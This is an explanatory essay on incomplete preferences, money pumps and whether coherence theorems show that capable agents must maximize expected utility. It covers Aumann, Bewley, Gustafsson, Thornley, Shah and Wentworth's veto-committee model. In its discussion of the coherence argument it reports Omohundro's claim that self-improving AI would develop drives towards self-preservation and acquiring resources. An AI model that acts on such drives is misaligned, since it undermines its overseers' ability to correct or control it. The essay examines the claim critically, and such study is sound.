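# Committees of Subagents, Incomplete Preferences and the Reach of Coherence Theorems

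## What are incomplete preferences, utility functions and money pumps?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. In the standard model, an agent has one utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it picks the option whose number is highest on average. An agent whose preferences are incomplete, meaning that they leave some pair of options unranked, does not fit this model. According to an old argument, agents should fit the model, because a clever trader can lead any agent that doesn't into a sure loss through a series of swaps, each of which the agent would gladly accept.

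Unranked pairs are fairly common in ordinary life. Suppose someone has the talent to be either a lawyer or a clarinettist and finds neither career better than the other. If she thought them equally good, she would prefer the legal career once it paid a thousand dollars more a year, but she may well find that she still prefers neither. By contrast, two jars with ten dollar bills in each are equally good, so anyone who likes money will prefer whichever jar gets an eleventh bill. The career example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives it as a typical case of options that resist comparison.

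Philosophers use the small-improvement test to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. In both cases, an agent prefers neither of two options. If it is indifferent, any improvement to either option, however slight, makes it prefer the improved one. If it has a preferential gap, it still prefers neither after some small improvements.

Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, objected that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness, since "better than" may have no sharp boundary and the two careers may be a borderline case. This is a real problem for theories of value, but it matters less for exploitation, which depends on whether a small gain or loss sways the agent. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the standard model, stipulates that insensitivity to some small losses is the mark of a gap. Without some such criterion,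 the distinction between gaps and ties would have no practical effect, because nobody could extract more money from an orthodox agent if all its ties were simply relabelled as gaps.

### Utility and the four axioms

The formal theory starts from a single relation, weak preference, where X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X both hold, the agent is indifferent between X and Y. If only X ≿ Y holds, the agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y. If neither holds, the agent has a gap between X and Y.

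The options may be lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Let u(o) be the utility of outcome o and p(o) its probability in a given lottery. The expected utility of the lottery is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over all the outcomes. If a concert has utility 10, a film 4 and an evening at home 0, then a coin flip between the concert and staying home has expected utility 5, which is more than the film's 4. An agent is an expected utility maximizer if there is a single function u such that, for all options X and Y, X ≿ Y exactly when X has at least as much expected utility as Y.

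John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over lotteries have a representation of this kind if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The preferences then determine the utilities, except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as on a temperature scale. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives computer-checked proofs of this result, so any dispute has to be about the axioms.

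Completeness requires that for any two lotteries the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann gave an example of someone who violates it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). A drinker prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is the probable result, and prefers the lottery when tea is more likely, but cannot name any probability of tea at which the two would be equally good.

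Transitivity requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Gustafsson's counterexample is a person with a sweet tooth who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair. This person can taste the difference between one lump and three, however, and prefers three.

Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery with some chance of X to the same lottery with Y in X's place. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because mixing a one-in-three chance of nothing into each of the first two options produces the second two. Many people reverse their preference in a closely related problem, the Allais paradox, because certainty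 seems to them valuable in itself.

Continuity requires that no outcome be infinitely better or worse than another. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

A utility function can't represent preferences with a gap, because of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. If the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers get different numbers, the agent should already prefer one of them. If they get the same number, the better-paid legal career must get a higher number than the clarinet, but the agent doesn't prefer it to the clarinet. Aumann showed that one can still find a function that assigns X the higher number whenever the agent prefers X to Y, though a higher number no longer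 implies a preference. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) uses a whole set of utility functions, and the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the set assigns X at least as high a number. One function might track income and another music. Because the functions must all agree, the set is a little like a committee whose members each hold a veto.

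### Choosing without preferring

People often object that gaps cannot exist in practice, because an agent has to do something. On this view, whichever contract the would-be lawyer signs is the one she prefers.

The economist Truman Bewley thought it was a confusion to define preference by choice. In *Knightian Decision Theory. Part I* (2002), which had circulated since 1986, he pointed out that this definition implies people always do what they want, even at gunpoint. On his view, preferences explain only some choices. In other cases, a person may toss a coin, follow habit or take whatever is nearer.

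Bewley conceded that an observer cannot detect a gap in someone's preferences from a single choice, because a person who has picked X over Y either will or will not take a small bribe to switch. The observer would need to see a pattern in which the person picks law on one occasion and the clarinet on another, and small bribes don't reliably change the choice in either direction. Much data collection cannot show such a pattern. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the human judgments developers use to align AI systems have this defect, because people must pick a winner every time and cannot answer "I can't compare these".

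An agent has a gap between two options if it compares them and still has no ranking of them. Not having compared them yet doesn't count as a gap, because completeness requires only a procedure that would produce a ranking. Gustafsson likens preferences to a pocket calculator, which stores no table of sums but can compute any sum on demand.

### The money pump

The axioms don't refer to trade or loss. The link to exploitation comes from a story that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955 and credited to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's telling, a dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The candidate also knows of an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. So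 she pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has the job she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

This is possible because the preferences form a cycle, a chain of strict preferences that leads back to its start. Acyclicity, the absence of cycles, is a weak condition that requires neither completeness nor transitivity. The coffee drinker with the sweet tooth has acyclic preferences that are complete but not transitive. An agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has no ranking of X against Z, has acyclic preferences that are neither complete nor transitive. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) uses a somewhat stricter condition, strong acyclicity, which also forbids loops where some of the links are ties and at least one is a strict preference. Strong acyclicity does not require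 completeness either. It holds exactly when the preferences have a completion, meaning a complete and transitive ordering that keeps every preference the agent already has and fills in the gaps. The preferences over the two careers have several completions, since the clarinet could go above both versions of the legal career, below both, or in between.

The dean's candidate is short-sighted, though, and a money pump that works only on short-sighted people proves little, because losing to someone who knows more than you do isn't evidence of bad preferences. If the candidate knows that exactly three offers are coming, she can reason backwards. Once she held B, she would pay to return to A, so accepting B would leave her with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C.

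Gustafsson's remedy is to reorder the offers. The candidate holds A, and the trader first asks for a small fee to go away and leave her with it. If she refuses, the trader will offer B for A, and if she refuses again, C for A. She would accept the last offer because she prefers C to A. Knowing this, she would accept the middle offer because she prefers B to C. Her first choice is therefore between A less the fee and B. She prefers A to B by more than the fee, so her foresight leads her to pay, even though she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

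She has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy available to her would have left her better off in some respect she cares about and worse off in none. In the words of Elga and Gustafsson (2026), victims of a money pump "give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free."

Her preferences also compelled her at every step, which makes the pump a forcing one. Gaps give rise to a milder kind. Let the lawyer-clarinettist hold an offer from a law firm. She may swap it for a place in an orchestra, since she doesn't prefer the law, and then swap the orchestra for the same legal job at a thousand dollars less, since she doesn't prefer the orchestra to that either. If she makes both swaps she has thrown away a thousand dollars a year. But nothing in her preferences required either swap, and she could have stopped after one with no cause for complaint. Such a pump is non-forcing.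 (Gustafsson believes that a more elaborate sequence of offers can force her hand after all, and Petersen that a sensible rule of choice protects her even from the mild version.)

We need to distinguish two standards. An agent is *unexploitable* if no forcing pump works on it. It is *opportunistic*, in Petersen's term, if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee, so it escapes non-forcing pumps as well. A lawyer-clarinettist who picks at random whenever she has no preference may be unexploitable, but she is not opportunistic. In *On Money Pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden had earlier made a similar distinction between invulnerability and what they called maximal opportunism. They found that behaviour can have both properties without satisfying any of the usual consistency assumptions, and they needed two further conditions to recover an ordinary ranking. This is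 a reason to be cautious about concluding that an agent has a utility function just because nobody can pump it.

### Does rationality require completeness?

People have doubted completeness for as long as they have seriously studied the axioms. Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of them. He thought the others also describe real people badly but are acceptable as ideals, whereas completeness is not. He questioned why a rational person should have a definite ranking of lotteries that are wildly hypothetical or too complex to grasp. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) still opens with Aumann's remark.

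Bewley's case against completeness was narrower. He kept completeness where everyone knows the probabilities but saw no justification for it where nobody does, and there he replaced the agent's single probability for each event with a range. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if it rains. Somebody who puts the chance of rain between 40 and 60 percent will buy the ticket for less than 40 cents and sell it for more than 60. At prices in between, neither buying nor selling is better than doing nothing. Bewley added an assumption of inertia, which says that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. The lawyer-clarinettist with inertia never makes the first swap, so the pump cannot start. Bewley acknowledged that inertia does not follow from rationality. A rational agent may still satisfy it, and he argued that it is enough to keep an agent with incomplete preferences safe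 from money pumps.

An agent can avoid sure losses without having a single utility function, even if its preferences are complete. Gustafsson mentions a rule that compares lotteries first by their chance of the worst outcome. The rule satisfies every axiom except continuity, and no money pump can bring an agent that follows it to a sure loss. Few people find such extreme caution attractive, and Gustafsson has a separate argument against it. Incompleteness is a more serious problem for the case for a single utility function, because his pumps for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the theorem needs all assume completeness. If an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid sure losses, that case loses its first step.

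## Which theorems say that an unexploitable agent maximizes expected utility?

For almost twenty years, some writers on artificial intelligence have treated the link between exploitation and utility functions as mathematically settled. Their reasoning, usually called the coherence argument, starts from the premises that any agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and that a sufficiently capable agent will not follow dominated strategies. They conclude that a sufficiently capable agent will behave like an expected utility maximizer, whatever its makers intended.

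People who defend the premise about dominated strategies usually appeal to "coherence theorems". If those theorems exist, a committee whose members can each veto any change must either have a utility function or be open to a sure loss.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, seems to have been the first to argue this way. He argued that an AI system able to rewrite itself would want to remove its vulnerabilities, meaning any preferences that make it lose resources for nothing. He concluded that the system would converge on the rational agent of von Neumann's economics, whatever its original design, and would develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity.

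Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument more concrete in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and an orange, having lost three apples and gained nothing. No single relative value of apples and oranges would justify all three trades. Yudkowsky argued that whenever this happens, some rearrangement of the trades would have left Alice with more of one fruit and no less of any other.

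This is not enough to establish a utility function. In Yudkowsky's other example, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible approves every project that costs less than $500,000 per life and none that costs more than $600,000. If no projects fall in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000, and he may have no price in mind. Someone with a preferential gap between apples and oranges could also spend one budget without waste, and an onlooker could infer an exchange rate from her purchases, but that rate might not fit her purchases the next year.

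Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that his examples were "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He referred readers to Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem for the real mathematics. Other writers have cited several other theorems.

### What the theorems assume

| Result | Starting point | Conclusion | Is completeness assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four axioms about preferences over lotteries | A utility function | Yes |
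| Savage | Axioms about preferences over acts with uncertain results | A utility function and probabilities | Yes |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms about preferences over propositions | Utilities and probabilities, less tightly fixed | Yes |
| Dutch book theorems | One price for each bet, and no sure losses | The prices behave like probabilities | Not for preferences in general, but every bet has a single price |
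| Cox | Numerical degrees of belief that combine consistently | The beliefs behave like probabilities | Not for preferences, but all beliefs are comparable |
| Complete class theorem | A utility for every outcome, and no dominated policies | The policy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | Yes |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a lottery as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that these probabilities can be read as objective chances, whereas Savage and Jeffrey had degrees of belief in mind. Savage derived degrees of belief from preferences between bets. If someone would rather win a prize on rain than the same prize on snow, she thinks rain is more likely. This method works only if she can compare the bets for every pair of events, so Savage had to assume completeness. If she sometimes can't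 compare two bets, the result is something like Bewley's range of probabilities. Bolker and Jeffrey similarly used preferences over propositions, such as "it rains and I have an umbrella". Neither Savage's theorem nor theirs involves trades or losses.

Dutch book theorems do concern losses. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell three kinds of ticket, each of which pays a dollar if it wins. The first costs 60 cents and wins if it rains. The second costs 70 cents and wins if the train is late, but its price is refunded if it doesn't rain. The third costs 20 cents and wins if it rains and the train is late. A trader sells him ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third. She makes four dollars if it stays dry and one dollar if it rains, whether or not the train is late. The bookmaker could have avoided this by charging 42 cents for the third ticket, since 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

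This is a good argument against the bookmaker's prices, but it concerns his beliefs, not his preferences. It also depends on his willingness to buy and sell at the same price, which Yudkowsky admitted would strike most newcomers as odd. Someone with separate buying and selling prices, as in Bewley's model, is much harder to exploit. Cox's theorem is even further from the coherence argument. It shows that if degrees of belief are numbers and combine in certain ways, they can be rescaled to obey the laws of probability, and it doesn't involve preferences.

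The complete class theorem, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, is the strongest candidate, because it is about dominated strategies. Suppose someone has to decide what to take with her before she knows the weather. An umbrella is worth 7 to her in rain and 5 in sunshine, a poncho is worth 3 and 6, and going without either is worth 0 and 10. The poncho is dominated, because tossing a coin between the other two options gives a higher average in both rain (3.5) and sunshine (7.5). The umbrella is not dominated, and it is the best choice for anyone who thinks the chance of rain is above five in twelve. Below that, going without is best, and the poncho is not best at any probability of rain.

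Wald's result generalizes this. With finitely many options and possible circumstances, and with coin tosses allowed, a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of nonzero probabilities. If the only circumstances are rain and sunshine, each policy can be plotted as a point, with its utility in rain on one axis and its utility in sunshine on the other. The undominated policies lie on the outer edge of the shape these points form. A straight line can touch the edge at any of these policies without cutting through the shape, and its slope gives the ratio of the two probabilities.

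But we assumed the numbers 7 and 5 from the beginning. The theorem gives probabilities to an agent that already has utilities, and an agent with a gap in its preferences doesn't have them. If she can't rank a dry walk against a wet one with a friend, we have no single number to plot, so we can't draw the edge or the line.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley concluded that there are no coherence theorems, meaning that nobody has proved the claim the coherence argument relies on, that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The theorems that start from axioms aren't about dominated strategies, the ones about betting and belief don't constrain preferences, and Wald's assumes completeness. Thornley thought Omohundro's derivation went wrong by ignoring completeness and continuity. He didn't think Gustafsson's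 later money pumps proved the claim either. They rest on substantive assumptions about how an agent chooses, and the money pumps for the three axioms other than completeness also assume completeness.

Some critics answered that this dispute is about the definition of "coherence theorem". Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems* applies the term to results about dominated strategies and to results that map consistent beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure. Savage's and Cox's theorems clearly fit this wider definition. Besides, every theorem has assumptions, and a summary in plain English will leave some of them out.

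One critic offered a small coherence theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any state of the world to any other, and that no round trip makes it pay out more than it receives. If it would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, then it must demand money to move from Z back to X, or the round trip would be a money pump. The theorem is valid and derives a kind of consistency from the absence of money pumps, but it does not give the agent a utility function. For example, the agent could demand five dollars to move from X to Y and another five to move back. Nobody can pump this agent, but no utility function fits both prices, because a gain in one direction should be an equal loss in the other. A committee might well set prices like these if one member preferred X and another preferred Y.

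I think the critics are right about the word "theorem", but that leaves the question of whether we may simply assume completeness. Some people think we may, because an agent with gaps in its preferences needs foresight and a special choice rule to avoid exploitation, and even then it may differ only slightly from an expected utility maximizer. Thornley accepted that the agent needs both, but pointed out that it can have any number of gaps, and an agent with many may behave quite differently. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspected that the money pump for completeness succeeds if we only want to predict behaviour and don't care how the agent actually makes decisions, but he did not develop the point.

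Assuming completeness rules out a veto committee, though, because disagreements among its members create gaps in its preferences.

A more ambitious reply is to try to prove the missing theorem. If agents with cyclic preferences can be money-pumped, and so can agents with incomplete preferences, then every unexploitable agent has complete and transitive preferences, and Wald's theorem implies that it maximizes expected utility.

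The money pump against cyclic preferences shows only that preferences should be acyclic, whereas Wald's theorem requires them to be transitive. An agent without cycles can still prefer A to B and B to C, but neither prefer one of A and C to the other nor be indifferent between them.

A trader could easily exploit the agent if it were indifferent between A and C. The agent would pay a dollar to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, then accept a dollar to go back to C, losing a dollar overall. With a gap between A and C, a dollar may not be enough to make it go back. The trader could instead start by offering a choice between A and C. If the agent takes C, she can charge it a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, leaving it with A and two pennies less than if it had chosen A at the start. But an agent that foresees these offers will take A immediately.

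The agent still behaves rather strangely. It would even pay a penny to take A at the start if it faced the same later offers, although it might have taken C in a plain choice between A and C. The agent is in effect paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but it isn't a dominated strategy, because the agent never ends up with something it likes less than another result it could have had.

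The argument that preferences must be complete has a similar weakness. The simple money pump against preferential gaps is non-forcing, meaning that the agent's preferences permit the losing trades but don't require them. An agent can avoid the pump with a policy of refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

Defenders of the theorem have asked for an example of something that steers the world effectively and avoids domination but has no utility function. One candidate is a fruit trader who follows the refusal policy and prefers one basket to another only if it holds at least as much of every fruit and more of some. She can make elaborate plans to get more fruit, and her preferences have a gap wherever a swap would give her fewer apples and more bananas. A rock wouldn't qualify, because we can describe it as indifferent between everything and so give it a constant utility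 function.

### Independence and continuity

Even an agent with complete preferences may not need all the other axioms to avoid exploitation. Yudkowsky's money pump against agents that violate independence uses a switch and a coin. If the coin lands tails, the player gets a million dollars when the switch is at A, or a 90 percent chance of five million when it is at B. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. Before the toss, she prefers a 45 percent chance of five million to a 50 percent chance of one million, so she pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands tails, she prefers a certain million to a 90 percent chance of five million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She ends up two pennies worse off after tails, and one penny worse off after heads, than if she had left the switch at A.

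*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay from March 2026, argues that this pump depends on more than her preferences. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows if an agent carries out its plans and its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. An agent can keep the first condition and give up the second, which Edward McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute player who has planned to leave the switch at B leaves it there after tails, even though a guaranteed million now looks better, so the trader never gets the second penny.

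The essay also claims, less convincingly, that a player can avoid exploitation by predicting her choices and planning around them. Suppose the switch starts at B, and she knows that after tails she will pay to move it to A. Before the toss she would rather it stayed at B, so she would pay a dollar to lock it there. She could have had the same gamble for free by not touching the switch. Foresight alone doesn't protect her, just as it didn't protect the dean's candidate when the trader reordered the offers. A resolute player does avoid exploitation, but only because she lets past plans affect her present choices, much as the fruit trader lets past refusals affect hers.

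For continuity, Bales found no pump in the literature that leads to a sure loss. The closest example involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would never accept any risk of C for the sake of A. If it also prefers A less a penny to B, it will pay that penny to eliminate any risk of C, however small. Many people would find this excessive, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent removes a risk in exchange for its penny. Bales noted that a system designed to reduce suffering might behave this way if it considered infinite suffering infinitely bad. He suggested that one could drop continuity, or even completeness too, and use a more permissive mathematical model, though such a model might predict very little.

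### Would a capable agent avoid every pump?

The coherence argument also assumes that capable agents don't follow dominated strategies. Bales doubted this too, and some of his evidence comes from committees. Companies operate under strong competitive pressure, yet many boards decide by majority vote. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. The board then has cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are transitive. Presumably companies keep majority voting because nobody exploits the cycles much, or because its benefits outweigh the harm.

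A weakness in an agent's preferences does no harm unless circumstances or an adversary trigger it. An adversary would have to know about it, want to use it and have the right goods to offer. Fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market would usually be easier ways to take advantage of the agent, and perfect preferences don't protect against them. Making preferences consistent also takes effort that could go into learning about the stock market. If an agent distinguishes finely enough between possible states of the world, exact expected utility maximization becomes computationally intractable.

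Omohundro's account of self-improvement has a further problem. Suppose an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A designs a successor, and breaks the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original system regards as paying to make things worse. Bales still thought exploitation would push AI systems closer to expected utility maximization than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet or where somebody is likely to exploit them. This conclusion is much weaker than Omohundro's, and it allows for departures from expected utility maximization that rarely lead to losses.

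### When any behaviour maximizes utility

Besides proving too little, the theorems have a conclusion that is, in one sense, too easy to satisfy. Bales imagined an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may have cyclic preferences, or it may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and got exactly that for three pennies. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares such cases to a round trip by air, after which the traveller is home with less money but doesn't think the airline has exploited her.

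Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed in 2018 that the same move works for any behaviour. Let h be the whole history so far and a an action the agent could take next. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and no other way of behaving scores more. If some actions would keep the agent running for longer, a deviation now could earn extra points later, so we set the score to zero for every step after the first deviation. By this standard, a robot that only twitches, a veto committee and the candidate who kept paying the dean are all perfect utility maximizers.

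This is compatible with Thornley's claim that an agent with gaps can't be an expected utility maximizer, because Thornley and Shah were describing different sets of outcomes. Thornley fixed the options in advance, say two careers and a slightly worse version of one of them, and asked whether one function could represent the agent's preferences among those. Shah allowed the outcome to include everything the agent did on the way. The fruit trader's refusals depend on what she has turned down before, so a function of whole histories can describe her behaviour perfectly, but no function of the final basket represents her preferences.

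The coherence argument therefore lets us predict behavior only if we limit what counts as an outcome. The simplest limit is to count only the state of the world at a given moment. Paying to go in a circle is then a waste. But this limit is too strict for many purposes, because under it an agent can't care whether it kept a promise or won a game fairly. Suppose instead that outcomes can include actions, and that a trading program copies a ruthless profit-maximizer whenever the ruthless choice is legal and otherwise makes no trade. The program perfectly maximizes some utility function over its situations and actions, but knowing this doesn't tell us whether it will break the law for money.

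*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the pursuit of goals. One possible connection is that if developers reward a system for its results, training will tend to remove habits such as paying to go in circles, and the system may come to care mostly about results. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on facts about how people build AI systems, which no theorem about dominated strategies establishes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the arguments do not apply to something without preferences that its choices could thwart. The twitching robot probably has no such preferences.

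Bales looked for ways to narrow down the utility functions. We might expect future systems to resemble current ones, or to have fairly simple goals because these are easier to compute with. We would also need to constrain the agent's probabilities, since strange enough beliefs can explain any action too. He acknowledged that once we know that much about what a system wants, we may learn more about its behaviour from that knowledge than from expected utility theory.

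## How can a committee be unexploitable without a utility function?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described an agent that has a gap in its preferences but still loses nothing to a clever trader. The agent prefers a pepperoni or mushroom pizza to a plain cheese one, and a pizza with both toppings to a pizza with only one. If offered a trade between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has.

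We can draw these preferences as a graph, with a dot for each pizza and arrows from worse pizzas to better ones. Arrows run from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both. The agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the second to the first. The preferences are incomplete because no path runs between pepperoni and mushroom in either direction, and acyclic because no path returns to its start.

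Wentworth interpreted the missing path as a disposition to keep the current option, much like Bewley's inertia, rather than as indifference. One could instead fill the gap with a completion, but some completions rank mushroom higher and others rank pepperoni higher, and neither kind describes an agent that refuses to swap in either direction.

### A vote on every swap

Wentworth's alternative was to model the agent as a unanimity committee. Suppose it has two members, who rate the pizzas like this:

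| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Both toppings | 3 | 3 |

The committee makes a swap only if neither member's rating falls. Both members welcome any swap that replaces cheese or adds a second topping. A swap from pepperoni to mushroom would lower the pepperoni lover's rating by a point, so she vetoes it, and the mushroom lover vetoes the reverse. The committee's choices therefore match the graph.

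No sequence of trades can leave this committee with something it likes less than what it had at first. That would require at least one member's rating to be lower at the end than at the start, and neither member's rating falls in any single trade. The argument holds however long the sequence is and however much the trader knows. The members don't need foresight, which the dean's candidate had but which didn't protect her.

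Suppose a trader tries to exploit the committee, and every dollar the committee holds is worth one point to each member. The committee will trade its pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza and a dollar, which changes the ratings from (2, 1) to (2, 3). The mushroom lover, now at 3, will agree to go back to pepperoni only if the committee ends up with two dollars in total, which gives (4, 3). The committee then has its original pizza back, and the trader has lost two dollars.

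The committee has no utility function because it has a preferential gap between the two pizzas, as the lawyer-clarinettist has between her careers. With the same numbers, a fifty-cent bonus is not enough to make the committee swap in either direction.

This guarantee only compares the end of the sequence with the start, and the committee may still pass up gains its members could have shared by making a deal. It also covers only swaps the committee can refuse. If someone takes the pizza away and tells the members to choose between pepperoni and mushroom, they have no current state to keep. One critic asked how close the mushroom pizza would have to come before the committee "has" it. Wentworth replied that in such cases the choice depends on the committee's internal workings, which its preferences don't capture.

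### How many members does it take?

Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind exists for any acyclic graph with finitely many options. The committee has one member for every completion of the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers X to Y, every completion ranks X higher, so no member vetoes a move from Y to X. If the agent has a gap between them, some completion ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher, so at least one member vetoes a move in either direction.

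This works only because a path of arrows counts as a preference, which makes the preferences transitive. The agent described earlier prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, and it can avoid losses by looking ahead. No unanimity committee has those preferences, because if no member objects to moving from C to B or from B to A, no member can object to moving from C to A. So unanimity committees are only some of the unexploitable agents.

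A committee with a member for every completion may be huge, but we can usually remove most of the members without changing any decision. The smallest number of members that still gives the same decisions is called the order dimension of the preferences, and it is two for the pizza graph. Complete preferences have order dimension one, so an ordinary agent with a utility function is a committee with one member.

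The order dimension doesn't depend much on how many gaps there are. Someone who cares about saving lives and about beauty, and won't trade one for the other, may have gaps between thousands of pairs of options, but a committee of two can represent these preferences. Now suppose an agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when it has all the other's toppings and at least one more. With ten available toppings, the committee needs ten members.

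The agent has a gap between a pizza with only olives and a pizza with everything except olives, so some member has to rate olives alone higher. This member must also respect the agent's actual preferences, which put everything-except-olives above mushrooms alone, and everything-except-mushrooms above olives alone. She therefore rates everything-except-mushrooms above mushrooms alone, so the committee needs another member who rates mushrooms alone higher. The same argument applies to every topping, so each one needs a different member.

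If we draw the graph at random, the order dimension grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. The number of possible states of the world is exponential in the number of atoms, so an agent with random preferences over all of them would need a committee whose size is about the square root of the number of atoms in the world. People's preferences are presumably not random, and most people care about a fairly small number of things, so this is not a serious estimate for a human being. It does show that a committee can exist mathematically and still be too large to be a useful description of an agent. Finding the smallest committee can also be hard. A computer can quickly check whether two members are enough, but checking for three or any larger fixed number is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems of that type.

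### Hidden state

Some agents seem to contradict themselves because their preferences depend on how they got where they are. Wentworth imagined a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but prefers Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. In a graph with one dot per city, the arrows showing these preferences form a cycle, which disappears if each city has two dots, one for each route. The traveller can never move from "New York via Philadelphia" to "New York via Washington", so the lack of a preference between them is harmless, and we can find a committee for the larger graph.

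The larger graph can need thousands of dots. For example, a diner might lose interest in each topping once he has it and prefer any topping he hasn't tried. He never goes in a circle, but with ten toppings his graph needs 5,120 dots, one for each combination of his current topping and the set he has tried. Wentworth thought it more natural to describe him as learning about toppings.

This method is also a little too permissive. If a dot can include an agent's whole past, no dot ever recurs, and even the candidate who kept paying the dean has acyclic preferences. Wentworth insisted that acyclicity is a real constraint. He compared it to a property of static electric fields, where moving a charge between two points takes the same energy by every route. Most conceivable fields, he noted, lack this property. But the comparison assumes a fixed set of points. As with Shah's utility functions, we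 have to limit what counts as an outcome before the theory rules anything out. Wentworth treated anything someone could offer the system in a trade as external, and reserved hidden state for the internal variables the system uses to choose.

His main example was a market, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth. In it, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Alice's utility from p peppers and m mushrooms is log p + ½ log m, and Bob's is ½ log p + log m, using base-10 logarithms. At a price of three peppers per mushroom, Alice is content when she has six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob when he has one and a half. An outsider then makes an all-or-nothing offer of 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, which is twice the going rate.

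If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade raises her utility from 7.230 to 7.255, so the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade lowers his utility from 6.540 to 6.477, so the market refuses. The price is the same in both cases, so an outsider who knows only the price can't predict whether the market will accept.

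But the totals were different, so some utility function over totals might account for both answers. Giving the market 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms in both cases rules this out. The same offer now doubles the peppers and halves the mushrooms. Alice, who gives peppers twice the weight of mushrooms, would gain about 0.15 from it, and Bob would lose about 0.15. No function of the totals can rank the same two totals both ways.

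A market like this is a unanimity committee, because nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off and nobody minds what happens to other people's goods. An outsider can't drain it by taking goods for nothing while leaving Alice and Bob as well off as before, because they have already made every trade that would benefit one without hurting the other. If we counted who owns what as part of the outcome, nothing would be hidden, but the market's preferences would still have gaps. It would have no preference between a rich Alice and a rich Bob, because neither would agree to hand over their wealth.

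### The economists' representative agent

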